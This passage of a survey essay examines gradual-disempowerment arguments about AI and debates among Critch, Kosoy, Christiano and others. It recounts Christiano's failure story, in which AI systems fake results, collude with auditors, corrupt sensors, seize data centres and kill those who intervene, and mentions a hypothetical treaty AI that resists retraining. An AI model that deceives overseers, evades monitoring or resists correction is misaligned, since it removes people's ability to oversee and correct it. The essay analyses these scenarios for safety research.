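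The fourth incentive is *anticipatory disinvestment*, in which people stop investing in human skills because they expect machines to make those skills worthless. A law firm that expects software to draft its contracts in five years will hire fewer trainees, and students who hear of this will choose other subjects. Ten years later there are fewer good lawyers, so the software looks better by comparison. This can happen before the machines are any good, and the shortage of lawyers would remain even if the software turned out to be disappointing.

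Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. *Relative disempowerment* in the economy could look very comfortable, with cheap goods, rising living standards and some source of income for most people. But people make up a shrinking part of an economy in which machines trade mostly with machines, and they have less and less say over what it builds. Residents of a port city might all be well off and still be unable to influence whether the port triples in size, because the companies that run it need neither their custom nor their labour.

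*Absolute disempowerment* begins when people can no longer secure what they need to live. This can happen without their income falling, if the price of land, energy or water rises faster than their income. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, one of the paper's authors compared future humans to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely work for them, and a few own index funds. But the city keeps growing, companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it, and eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell and then go broke paying rent.

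The author offered this as the closest simple analogy they had found and invited people to point out where it fails. The analogy supplies the missing step about owners, who can live on their property only as long as the income from it keeps up with the price of what they need. But an owner of shares in the growing city would normally become richer as the city grew. The monkeys go broke because they earn less than everyone else and cannot keep up with rents or taxes, so a lot depends on who sets the taxes and whether the law protects small owners, which the economy alone does not decide.

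### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean roughly the beliefs, customs, stories and habits that people learn from each other. These change by a kind of evolution, in which some variants spread and others die out. Until recently only human minds could carry these variants, so a belief that ruined its holders had trouble spreading for long. People also steer culture deliberately when they choose what to read, what to teach their children and whom to admire.

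*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an otherwise fairly critical reply, calls it a great point that cultural evolution has stayed within limits that keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that those limits would no longer apply once AI had made human labour obsolete. But the limits have always allowed a lot of misery, because they rule out only customs that make a society collapse. Harmful customs such as foot-binding lasted for centuries because a group could practise them and still feed itself.

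AI could enter culture because it is cheap and adapts to what each person wants. Software can write a song for one listener, keep a lonely person company at any hour and answer every letter in the tone the reader likes best. Network effects add to this, because a product is more useful when other people use it too. A teenager whose friends all talk about programmes that an AI system made for their group would have less to say to them if she switched the system off. Each of them might still prefer that the whole group did without it.

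AI systems would also become part of the audience. When people let assistants choose their news, a journalist who wants to reach readers has to write stories the assistants will select. This could change what spreads, even if people still write most of it.

In relative disempowerment, people go on painting, singing and arguing, and may enjoy more art than any earlier generation. But most new ideas come from machines, and whether an idea succeeds depends less and less on human judgement. In absolute disempowerment, culture becomes harmful to people. They might come to hold beliefs that harm them, or become unable to judge for themselves whether the change was good. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, mentions in its summary of the 2025 paper's cultural argument that people might be manipulated through their vulnerabilities.

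Culture also poses a special difficulty because it shapes the preferences people use to judge it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls this the reflexivity problem. Someone whose idea of friendship has changed over ten years of talking to software may simply think their tastes have changed, whereas they would notice losing a job to a machine. On this view, boycotts, public consultations and elections offer little protection because they depend on people noticing a loss and minding it.

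The argument explains why cultural drift could go unopposed, but the claim that the drift is invisible is too strong. Older people remember how things were, and foreigners can compare because cultures change at different speeds. Many parents, for example, object to their children's phones. The argument is also hard to test, since its defenders can read both complaint and contentment as signs of the problem. Instead of measuring how satisfied people feel, researchers could ask them to give up an AI companion for some months and then see whether they wanted it back.

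### The state

People steer a state explicitly through elections, courts and protest. The state also depends on them for taxes, soldiers and officials, which limits what a ruler can do. A president who wants troops to fire on a crowd needs troops who will obey, and a government that drives its engineers abroad loses the taxes they would have paid.

Kulveit and colleagues emphasise taxes, and argue that states funded mainly by AI profits would have little incentive to represent their citizens. Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxation and representation matters so much. He recalls Mitt Romney's remarks in the 2012 presidential campaign about the 47 per cent of Americans who paid no income tax, and who could still vote. He looks instead at people's ability to strike, rebel or simply not be there to do the work if a government fails them badly enough. If he is right, the dangerous moment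 comes when a government can put down a revolt and keep the power stations running without human help, which may be long after machines start to provide most of its revenue.

Geopolitical rivalry is the strongest incentive for governments to reach that point. A defence ministry that has people check every step of its planning will fear a rival that does not. The same fear applies to weapons research, intelligence and eventually any policy that affects economic growth. Everyday administration provides a milder incentive, because software can process benefit claims faster and more cheaply than clerks. But governments face weaker competition than companies, which may go bankrupt in a year if they are badly run. A badly run state can last for generations unless someone invades it. A government that kept its human officials would therefore have more time than a company to find out whether keeping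 them was a mistake.

Relative disempowerment could leave elections and constitutions in place, and public services might be excellent. But machines would draft laws so long, and so quickly, that no legislator could follow them, and parliament would approve them because the alternatives were worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for this case, in which people keep their formal authority after losing their effective influence. In absolute disempowerment, citizens have no protection from the state. It can take away their freedoms or stop supporting them, and no soldier or clerk will refuse the order.

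### How one system's problem becomes another's

People already use one societal system to correct another. Governments break up monopolies, newspapers expose ministers' misconduct, and voters punish parties that let companies poison rivers. One might expect these checks to work against AI too, so that a society that lost its economic leverage could make up for it politically.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that the economy, the state and culture also influence each other in harmful ways. Companies that profit from replacing people have a reason to spend part of the profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. If they succeed, they can replace more people and have more to spend. A drift in the economy would therefore weaken the state and the culture that people had hoped to use against it.

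A second difficulty arises even if the lobbyists fail. Suppose a country decides to share the wealth from AI among its citizens. The figures below are invented and leave out taxes on spending and any income citizens get from shares.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 400 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 380 |
| Tax on wages, at 30 per cent | 18 | 6 |
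| Tax on profits, at 20 per cent | 8 | 76 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 82 |
| Payments to citizens | 0 | 50 |
| Citizens' income after tax | 42 | 64 |
| Revenue left for public services | 26 | 32 |

The policy works, in that citizens have about 50 per cent more to spend and public services have more money. But before automation, taxes on wages brought in about 69 per cent of revenue, so a government that ruined its workforce would have lost most of its income. Now they bring in about 7 per cent (6 out of 82), and the government would save 50 by cancelling the payments to citizens. Those payments make up almost four-fifths of citizens' income.

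Redistribution moves the burden of alignment from the economy to the state. Before, employers supplied most people's income because they needed the work, regardless of what politicians thought. Afterward, that income depends on the state continuing to serve people whose taxes it hardly needs. Citizens can still vote, and votes can do a lot. Rich democracies pay large pensions to retired people partly because pensioners vote. But pensioners live among voters who expect to become pensioners themselves, and in the automated country the companies that supply 76 of the 82 would have both a motive and the means to argue for lower payments. If citizens tried to secure the payments through a strong public belief that everyone deserves them, the burden would move to culture.

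*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) responds to the same worry by urging governments to tax tokens, the small units of text that AI systems process, before they lose the incentive to do so. It compares the danger to the situation in oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state supports many of its citizens generously while giving them little say, which is closer to relative disempowerment. Passing the tax early would establish a source of revenue, but it would not give later governments a reason to keep paying the money out, because a state that lived on token taxes would need its citizens' work no more than an oil state does.

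The third difficulty is that people may become less able to resist as their reasons to resist grow. The technology that frees a government from relying on its taxpayers could also give it unprecedented influence over what they read and believe, making it harder for them to organise. Kulveit and colleagues discuss several kinds of remedy, beginning with ways to measure how much influence people still have, but emphasise that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

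These mechanisms might not reinforce each other without limit. Companies in different industries lobby against each other, and a government that depends on profit taxes has its own reasons to keep companies under control. The argument shows that one healthy system cannot be relied on to repair another. How quickly the systems would decline together is an empirical question that an example with invented figures cannot answer.

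### Is comfortable powerlessness a catastrophe?

A permanent loss of humanity's potential counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, so Kulveit and colleagues can apply the term to a world in which people live well but have no influence over the future. They also argue that people need a large amount of resources, on a global scale, to flourish, and that nothing would protect those resources if people permanently lost their influence everywhere. The loss could then plausibly end in human extinction or a similar outcome. On this view, relative disempowerment is dangerous partly because it leaves people unable to prevent absolute disempowerment.

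*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is more exact, counting surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of regaining it. The paper represents influence by a number from 0 (none) to 1 (strong) and treats the chance of losing it permanently as a separate quantity. The distinction matters because people under a stable dictatorship may have very little influence today but good prospects of regaining it. The scale does not show how influence is shared among people, and which forms of influence count is a normative question, so different observers could give the same society very different numbers.

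Many people would not call it a catastrophe if humans lived safe and prosperous lives but could not steer the world. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the forum post by Kulveit and colleagues, suggested that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could even be good from an impartial point of view. Groups have often lost relative power as economies grew, and his main example is the aristocracy, which lost influence because of the industrial revolution. Few people now regret this. A related objection is that most individuals have never been able to steer the world. A medieval peasant had almost no influence on the future of civilisation, and a voter in a country of 300 million has hardly more.

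Some readers of Mowshowitz's post were also content with less. One thought that an acceptable future might have humans living like housecats among much more powerful creatures who mostly cared for them, but that even this would be very hard to achieve. Another argued that humanity's potential would technically survive if one billionaire took over the Earth, killed nearly everyone else and lived a very rich life with obedient AIs. A third reader found this disgusting. Hardly anybody would call that outcome acceptable, so "potential" alone seems too narrow a measure of what people want to protect.

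The most promising reply to Barnett is to give up the idea that individuals steer society. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives, and that its goals emerge from billions of people acting through markets, institutions and culture. Control at this scale is the collective capacity to set and revise goals. An abolitionist in 1780 had very little influence on the slave trade, but she lived in a society that could turn against slavery, and it did. If this reply is right, comfortable people without influence lose the ability to correct mistakes, including those nobody has noticed yet. Mowshowitz similarly but more bluntly observes that people have always been able to say "whoops" eventually and replace a system that had failed them.

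The comparison with the aristocracy is also weaker than it looks. Aristocrats lost power to other humans, who needed the same air and food, and the laws that replaced aristocratic privileges also protected the aristocrats. They could vote, buy shares and marry industrialists. Disempowered humans would depend on systems that do not share those needs, and would have no comparable way to join the new ruling class. Barnett can answer that an impartial observer should also count the new economy's achievements and whoever benefits from them. The disagreement then turns to whether AI systems have interests that matter, which the paper does not try to settle.

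Part of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. If someone could guarantee people a comfortable life forever, the practical worry about resources would disappear, and the only remaining objection would be the loss of collective control. That loss would still be a catastrophe to someone who thinks humanity should be able to change its course, but not to someone who cares only about welfare. No such guarantee exists, however, and people without influence could not enforce one, so the practical worry is enough to make relative disempowerment a serious risk on either view.

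### What changed between 2021 and 2025

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* presents culture and the state mainly as obstacles that fail. Kulveit and colleagues treat each as a system that could drift on its own, even if the economy stayed roughly as it is.

The 2025 paper also made human participation the centre of its argument. Critch touches on it when he writes that the companies eventually have no further need to appease humans, and the passage on economic displacement in ARCHES uses the related idea of bargaining power. Critch had also come close to the idea that a whole society can be more or less aligned. He reported that the computer scientist Stuart Russell sees learning human preferences as a problem that a technological society has to solve through its aggregate behaviour. The 2025 paper turned these remarks into a theory of why societies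 serve people, and added the distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. In Critch's stories, that distinction appears only as the difference between the comfortable middle and the fatal end.

The 2025 paper drops the production web's detailed extinction plot. It has no fortified factories, no timetable and no day on which the oxygen runs low. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process could plausibly lead to extinction, but they do not have to answer the hardest question about the production web, which is why companies that began by selling to people would let the drinking water run out. The lack of detail also makes their argument harder to attack. Christiano and Kosoy could point to the step in Critch's story where a company stopped serving its owners, but critics of the later paper have fewer definite steps to examine.

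Mowshowitz notes that "gradual" in the title only contrasts with the standard story of a sudden takeover. He reports that Benjamin Todd, who had summarised the paper, thought disempowerment could happen over perhaps five to ten years. Mowshowitz expected that the point of no return could come even sooner, well before people noticed much harm.

The two arguments also differ in how much they depend on competition. An enforceable agreement to slow down would stop the production web. It would also help against gradual disempowerment, since competition is one of the main reasons to replace people. But a world government with an automated workforce and no rivals would still not need its citizens' labour, and they would have to rely on its goodwill.

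## The objection that aligned AI would prevent these outcomes

Critch and Kulveit et al. both claim that people could lose control of the world even if every AI system did roughly what its owner wanted. Many alignment researchers doubt this. They think a system that really served its owner would notice the danger, warn the owner and help to avert it, so any story in which this doesn't happen must include a misaligned system. If they are right, solving single-single alignment would also prevent the multipolar failures.

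Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano argued for this view in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, and Critch answered both at length.

### Kosoy: aligned systems could invent cooperation

Kosoy said the stories confused her because the management assistants and DAOs in them clearly do not pursue the goals of the people who own or use them. She accepted that several systems, each loyal to a different user, could create a separate problem, like fishing crews that overfish a shared lake and all end up with less, though careful design might prevent it. But she did not see this problem in the stories as Critch had written them. Critch replied that it was exactly the problem he meant.

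She then argued that good single-single alignment might solve this problem too. Suppose engineers can align one system with one owner, but nobody knows how to make such systems cooperate with each other. The owners could ask the systems to work it out. The systems would also have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that their counterparts would do the same.

In a hypothetical example, two companies each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each earns 3, and if both race, each earns 1. If only one races, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. Each company earns more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and earn 1 instead of 3.

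Now suppose one company installs a manager that can inspect the other company's manager and holds back only if the other will hold back too. It races against a racer and earns 1, as before, but it earns 3 against a manager of its own kind. If the chance of meeting its own kind is *p*, it can expect to earn 1 + 2*p*, which is more than 1 whenever *p* is above zero.

This argument relies on free, reliable inspection. If inspection costs *c*, switching is worthwhile only when 2*p* is greater than *c*. If a rival can fake the program it shows inspectors, the cooperative company gets 0. Kosoy claimed only that cooperation could plausibly reduce to single-single alignment, and said the question needed much more research. Critch wanted research on transparency and fairness between AI systems, which is roughly what reliable inspection would need. So they differ mainly on whether people have to do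 this work beforehand or can leave it to the first aligned systems.

Leaving it to the systems takes time, and in Critch's stories the companies are in a hurry. Kosoy's argument also applies only if owners have aligned their systems. If some have not, she suspected the only option was to make sure that aligned systems get a significant head start.

### Christiano: what happens to the shareholders?

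Christiano accepted a large part of the production web story. He thought competition would also force an aligned company to automate fully, join the network of trades and produce about as efficiently as it could. But he did not understand why the company would then stop serving its shareholders. Competition affects how a company makes its money, but the owners can still decide what to do with it.

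Critch wrote that each company could loosely be described as maximising production. Christiano replied that the web rewards companies that produce, whether or not they value production for its own sake, and that companies today produce to get something else. If a company came to value production itself, perhaps someone who wanted production as a means had delegated to a system that wanted it as an end, which is a failure of single-single alignment. Otherwise some new kind of agent must have formed out of the many companies, and Critch had not described one.

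Christiano asked Critch to describe the decisions of one aligned AI chief executive while its company stops benefiting people. It might hand over to an unaligned successor, but then Kosoy's objection applies. Or it might want to benefit people but spend more on growth and less on them, for fear that its rivals will overtake it. Christiano asked why, in that case, it could not accumulate resources as before and still let its shareholders decide how to use them. He thought that caring about human values would slow growth very little.

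Christiano also saw no reason why an aligned AI chief executive would not explain the situation to the worried board members, particularly since the coming catastrophe would ruin its own plans and it would need human help to prevent it. He allowed that even the aligned systems might not see the danger, but found it hard to say how without a description of the mechanism.

The ending puzzled him for a similar reason. When the water and oxygen run low, the machines still manage to build factories and supply electricity. If the machines worked for people, they would put the same effort into securing what people need to live.

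I know of no passage in the original stories that answers these questions. But Christiano's argument protects only shareholders, since intent alignment leaves out everyone else's interests. It also assumes that companies aim at their shareholders' good, whereas another commenter pointed out that companies are generally supposed to maximise the value of their shares. For example, a retired teacher whose pension fund owns a chemical plant upstream of her house may gain from the share price but lose her drinking water. The commenter thought that confusing share value with shareholders' good could be lethal, because it makes people complacent about how well companies serve human interests.

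Christiano also remarked that Critch's argument seemed to apply just as well to people who trade with each other, yet most of what they make ends up as things people want. Critch accepted the comparison, and did not think people had mostly lost sight of their goals, but he thought they were on a slippery slope. He said many already feel their employers use them for purposes unconnected with their own values, and only a minority have enough choice of jobs to avoid it.

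### Critch: the boards stop checking in

Critch answered with a mechanism that the original stories had left out. At first, the automated chief executive and its board hold regular *alignment check-ins*, where it reports its actions and plans and the board corrects it. These meetings help it serve the board better than it otherwise would.

The meetings also slow the company down. A rival that holds fewer of them closes deals sooner, so the board eventually tells its chief executive to do more without asking. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Other boards make the same choice for the same reason. They all wish the others would stop, but neither the boards nor their chief executives manage to reach an agreement.

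This explains why the chief executive does not sit down with the board to discuss the danger. It has already warned the board, which has since told it to move faster than long discussions allow. It is obeying its owners when it speeds up, but the speed forces it to make more trade-offs that they would rather not make, and the company as a whole serves people less well.

Critch gave a similar explanation for the shortages of water and oxygen. By the time they occur, the machines' alignment with human values has been falling for years, because companies manage to strike bargains over simple objectives such as production but not over complicated ones. Two companies can easily agree on a thousand tonnes of steel by March, but an agreement to leave enough clean water for everyone downstream involves far more parties, who would first have to settle what "enough" means.

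He also thought that organisations whose only plan for their resources is to acquire more tend to outcompete organisations that want something in particular, such as for people to have good relationships with their children. He agreed with Christiano that supporting people takes few resources in the long run, but thought that ignoring them could bring a decisive advantage early on.

Critch's mechanism better explains why a board and its AI chief executive would stop talking than why the company's profits would not be spent on human needs. A board that cancels its regular meetings still has the right to call one. It could leave its chief executive alone for five years and then order it to spend half the profits on clean water, and an intent-aligned chief executive would obey. An aligned system could also judge when its board would want to hear from it, and one urgent message takes very little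 time.

Critch's best reply is that the message would not help. The board members would read it and agree that the situation was terrible, but conclude that by stopping alone they would only lose their business to rivals. Whether they are right depends on how much growth the company would lose by spending money on people.

### Alignment as a yes or no, and alignment as a number

Critch thought that he and Christiano were using the word "aligned" differently. Christiano seemed to treat alignment as *boolean*, a property that a system either has or lacks. Critch treated it as a *scalar*, a quantity that can be higher or lower, or as a process that raises that quantity. He preferred this usage because he thought alignment researchers would probably find ways to raise the quantity, but were much less likely to find a way to guarantee perfect alignment.

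He also thought it dangerous to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were 1. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is practically zero.

As an example with invented numbers of how this could apply to check-ins, suppose an automated chief executive makes 1,000 decisions a month, each decision preserves 0.9999 of the executive's alignment with the board, and every check-in restores that alignment to 1.

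| Time since the last check-in | Decisions made | Alignment remaining |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Three months | 3,000 | 0.74 |
| One year | 12,000 | 0.30 |
| Five years | 60,000 | 0.002 |

Critch used his figures to warn against rounding up, and did not claim that companies lose alignment in this way. Multiplication is right only if each error builds on the one before. If a chief executive orders slightly too much sand a thousand times, the errors only add up to a lot of spare sand. Multiplication is a better model if each version of the management software trains the next and passes on a slightly distorted version of the board's goals.

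Corrections can also stop errors from growing without limit. Suppose that each decision adds an error of 0.0001, but the system also corrects 1 per cent of its accumulated error. The total error then levels off at about 0.01, however many decisions follow. Critch guessed that Christiano might believe in something similar, a *basin of convergence* in which a system that starts out sufficiently well aligned moves towards perfect alignment. In that case it would make sense to call a system "aligned" once it was inside the basin. Critch doubted that the basin was very wide, or that anyone could define it without considering the social setting, including how other parties bargain.

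### From monthly meetings to none

An example makes the difference between the two uses of the word easier to see. Suppose a cement maker has an automated chief executive and a board that represents its owners. In January the chief executive proposes buying a valley's water rights. The rights are cheap, and the plant needs water. The board refuses because a town in the valley drinks that water. The table shows the company as its check-ins become rarer, with the verdicts that each side's definition seems to imply.

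| Check-ins | What happens | Kosoy and Christiano (is it trying to do what its owners want?) | Critch (how closely does it match what people want?) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | The board refuses the purchase, and the chief executive drops it. | Aligned. It made a poor proposal and accepted the correction. | Highly aligned, and a little more so after the meeting. |
| Quarterly | A rival begins to sign contracts within a day. The chief executive warns that with fewer meetings it will misjudge the board more often, and the board accepts this. | Aligned. It was candid and is doing what the board asked. | Slightly less aligned in each decision, because the boards could not agree on a common pace. |
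| Yearly | The chief executive buys the water rights of a second valley between meetings. The board dislikes this but keeps the rights, since a rival would buy them. | Aligned if it misjudged the board or was following an order to put growth first. Misaligned if it knew that the board would want it to refuse and bought them anyway. | Less aligned again, whatever its motive was. |
| None | The chief executive buys water rights wherever they are profitable. | Aligned if it would still stop when the board told it to. Misaligned if it would not. | Badly aligned with human values, though the board approved every cut in the meetings. |

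Christiano would look for a point at which the chief executive stops obeying the board. If the chief executive always obeys, the townspeople can have their water back as soon as the board wants it. Critch's argument doesn't require disobedience, because the board may keep preferring the company's survival to the town's water until a change of mind would no longer help.

The townspeople probably wouldn't care much which word was correct. They own no shares, and even in January their water depended on the board's kindness.

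### Christiano's own failure story

On 7 April 2021, a week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. He had written it a few months earlier, and Critch's post reminded him to share it because he thought the two were similar in many ways. Both stories have cheap goods, contented citizens, competing states, and automated factories that mostly make parts for other automated factories. But the machines in Christiano's story are misaligned from the start.

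In the story, people at first train AI systems by judging their work. When they can no longer understand a factory design or an investment plan, they judge the results instead: whether shareholders get paid, whether cities survive war games, whether the numbers in their bank accounts go up. The systems soon learn to make results look good on paper. An AI financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter with no revenue behind it. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the reports from it.

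People fix all of these problems. They penalise an adviser if a fraud later comes to light, and they add satellites, cameras and auditors to check the other auditors. When criminals begin to use untraceable drones, governments bring in new surveillance and bookkeeping that make someone answerable for every attack, and the cities are safe again. States sign treaties that seem to work. But other machines build and maintain these protections, and eventually no human understands how they operate.

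People then lose the ability to tell a real warning from a false one. Ordinary automated auditors sent to a suspicious factory find no problem, while auditors trained to be more sceptical always find one but cannot demonstrate it in a way people understand. For a long time people could still shut everything down, but no country can do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant.

Eventually the machines break into the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the records with false images in which everything is going perfectly. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and people end up dead or powerless.

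Christiano explained in the comments that none of the machines in the story are intent aligned. Each one looks for plans whose results people will judge good in hindsight, and faking the evidence forever is one such plan. He called this an *outer* alignment failure, because the systems pursue a natural version of their training objective, and that objective was wrong. In an *inner* failure, a system would learn some other goal during training. He considered the near absence of inner failures one of the least realistic parts of the story.

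He did not offer the story as his forecast. In it, alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society is more competent and the outcome is worse. He guessed that the story fell at about the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations on each. He expected people to have longer to work on these problems than in the story, with AI's help, and to make much more progress. He estimated that the change from a slightly strange world to an unrecognisable one would take 3 to 30 years, and set his story near the fast end. He also thought society would probably do worse than in the story, with AI systems committing fraud and theft everywhere until the means of correcting them broke down.

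The two stories can look the same from the outside, but they differ in how an AI system would answer if asked whether people were losing control. In Christiano's story, the answer is worthless because the system says whatever people will judge to be good. In Critch's revised story, the AI chief executive answers honestly, and its board still decides to carry on.

### Do the stories need both failures?

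Rohin Shah reviewed the stories together and found both plausible. Critch presented his mainly as a failure of coordination and Christiano presented his as a failure of intent alignment, but Shah thought both failures contributed a great deal to each story's plausibility. If either failure were absent or much less severe, he would no longer find the stories very plausible.

On Shah's view, good enough alignment would prevent these particular catastrophes, as Kosoy and Christiano thought. An effective agreement to slow down would also prevent them, even with badly aligned systems, because people in Christiano's story could have stopped the factories while they still understood them. Shah thought that technical researchers would do somewhat more good by working on alignment. His view is harder to reconcile with Critch's stronger claim that alignment leaves the main danger in place. Anyone defending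 that claim would have to describe a catastrophe in which the systems serve their owners well throughout.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Critch would have called the companies in his story "imperfectly aligned", but was happy to call them "misaligned" if Christiano preferred. He also told Kosoy that he respected her decision if she wanted to count cooperation and fairness as alignment research. His post shows how easily the labels can change when it quotes a case from AI Impacts, a project that studies the long-term effects of AI. In this case, an AI gives a businessman called Bob a great business in exchange for a future shaped by the AI's own values. Critch listed this as an example of systems that do what their users want, but according to the quoted passage, the bad outcome required both misuse by Bob and a misaligned AI.

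Some of the disagreement between Christiano and Critch remains even when they define their terms the same way. Christiano expects an AI chief executive that is very well aligned but imperfect to stay responsive and to warn people in time for them to act. Critch expects small departures to accumulate while the boards fail to agree. A few years of experience with automated managers might show who is right.

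A later reviewer of Critch's post sided with Kosoy and Christiano on the larger question. The reviewer agreed that some important problems have nothing to do with agency, but thought that the biggest ones concern agents and their goals, and that the post distracted people from those.

### Shell games and flinches

Since Kulveit and colleagues describe no particular company that betrays its owners, critics have looked at what their paper assumes about AI systems in general. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way of looking at misalignment and the concentration of power, and denies that it is an important risk of its own. To count as one, a scenario would have to meet three conditions:

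- it does not rely crucially on misalignment;
- it ends with all humans disempowered, instead of a few humans holding the power;
- it is about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or a coup that uses AI.

The writer had not heard of a scenario that met all three conditions. The second is open to dispute. If automation leaves a thousand shareholders in charge and eight billion people without influence, nearly everyone has suffered the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It still matters in practice whether anyone holds power, because people could then try to stop particular individuals instead of facing a process that nobody controls.

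The same writer made an exception for systems with an intermediate level of misalignment, which do not seek power but do not serve people quite faithfully either. The writer considered this case distinct and worth some thought, but only "maybe" plausible. It also fairly describes Critch's automated chief executive, so the two disagree less here than their conclusions suggest.

Kulveit thought that many people were avoiding the argument, and in a follow-up, *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, he described some patterns in their responses. The *shell game* is named after the fairground trick in which the operator keeps moving a pea from one cup to another. Someone who studies one part of society assumes that another part, which they know less well, will solve the problem, as when an economist counts on the state to share out the wealth. Each such answer can sound reasonable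 alone, but no one takes responsibility for the problem. In the *flinch*, people turn away from the argument towards threats that seem more definite.

Some readers objected to the diagnosis, and one told Kulveit not to psychoanalyse people who had simply read a summary and found it unconvincing. That reader expected a faster takeoff and more concentrated power, and thought that AI systems trained to serve institutions would be so obviously at odds with human flourishing that people might well act against their short-term incentives. Kulveit replied that he was describing how people engaged with the argument, not complaining that they ignored it. Another reader defended the criticism, saying that the shell game is a real fallacy that one can point out without guessing at anybody's motives, and compared it to bystanders who each expect someone else to call an ambulance.

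Another commenter thought that people who preferred more definite threats did so consciously and would stand by that choice. The commenter proposed working through detailed examples. If someone says that the state will handle the problem, the two sides should work out what that state would look like in five years. Researchers who were pessimistic about single-single alignment had persuaded people this way, with detailed failure scenarios that others could accept or reject.

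Some readers asked for an example that begins after people have solved single-single alignment and ends with all humans dead or having permanently lost control. One argued that most such worlds would avoid an existential catastrophe, because a few people with greatly enhanced abilities would still determine much of the future. Another commenter replied that a few humans would probably survive, but that their wishes would change beyond recognition. In this commenter's view, people handle a huge increase in power as badly as AI systems might. Even a perfectly obedient AI would need an owner wise enough not to ruin everything, and the commenter trusted nobody to be that owner.

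That reply is a large concession, because the danger now comes from the owners' character, and competition between them is no longer essential. It also means that aligned AI contributes to the catastrophe, since a ruler whose machines carry out mad orders exactly will do more damage than one whose ministers refuse them.

### Could people just ask?

The most direct recent form of the objection is that if we had wise and aligned AI, we could ask it whether we were losing control and how to keep it. One commenter responded by asking who "we" would be. A minister, a shareholder and a laid-off clerk could each ask their own assistant, and each might get an answer that suited them. The commenter also thought the idea of an AI that is both wise and aligned with a single person was incoherent. One possible reason is that a wise adviser sometimes has to put other people's interests ahead of the client's,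 which conflicts with pure loyalty to the client.

The commenter then imagined an assistant that does answer honestly. It tells the citizen that they are being gradually disempowered and that they need to reform the government massively to avoid this. But it cannot advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and overseers loyal to the government are watching it. It offers some mental health advice instead. The joke's serious point is that developers may align a system partly by making it obey the law and accept supervision, and that these same safety measures could stop it from helping people change the institutions that supervise it.

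Another participant questioned what it means to say that alignment is "solved". Suppose that any owner can easily get a system that tries to do what the owner wants. The system might still tell its owner that it can build a successor with only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, and that an aligned successor would let the owner survive the competition. The owner may well agree. After five such choices, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 59 per cent, and after ten it would be about 35 per cent. The owner can still end up with a misaligned system even though the original one deceived nobody and followed its instructions. The pattern is the same as in the abandoned check-in, but the stakes of each decision are much higher.

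A stricter definition of alignment might rule this out. The same participant suggested that solving alignment could mean that the AI plays a nearly optimal game of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a human and a machine share a goal that only the human knows. The machine has to learn the goal by watching and asking, so it would value check-ins. But the standard game has one human, one machine and no competitors, so it does not cover what the pair should do when a rival gains by asking fewer questions.

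*Alignment is not all you need* lists coordination as the first of several problems that would remain even if people solved alignment perfectly. Whoever deploys advanced AI first gains an advantage, so developers are under strong pressure to rush. A developer could know how to align a system and still skip part of the work to save a month.

People who trust aligned AI also reply that the systems could help their owners reach an agreement. One commenter pointed to *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which American and Chinese systems design a new AI called Consensus-1. It puts enforcing the treaty between the two countries above any later order or attempt to retrain it. The commenter concluded that, once people can align a superintelligence, coordination should be at least as easy as any other strategy that relies on one. A reader of Kulveit's follow-up added that AI systems can copy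 and merge themselves, which removes many of the bottlenecks that make human agreements difficult.

Consensus-1 is a version of Kosoy's idea that uncooperative systems could design cooperative ones. Such a system is much easier to imagine with two parties than with the thousands of companies in the production web. The two governments would have to agree to build it before either had gained too much by racing. They would also be giving it power over both of them, and neither could correct it afterwards, so a small flaw in its alignment would be permanent.

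An honest AI adviser might also have little to recommend. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz expects gradual disempowerment to remain a problem in worlds that have survived misaligned superintelligence, and he knows of no good solution. All the options he has seen look horrible to him, and he expects them to look worse to anyone who rejects on principle every collective method of steering the future. If he is right, people might ask an aligned AI how to keep control, understand its answer, and still refuse to follow it.

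## The objection that societies would push back

People might prevent a slow loss of control even if loyal AI systems would not. Governments break up companies, workers go on strike, and voters vote out parties that fail them. The scenarios described by Critch and by Kulveit and colleagues include little successful resistance, and two critics find them implausible for that reason. Carl Shulman argued in 2021, in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, that a few powerful governments would step in. Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argued in August 2026, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that open conflict would interrupt the loss of control.

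### Shulman: a few governments could call a halt

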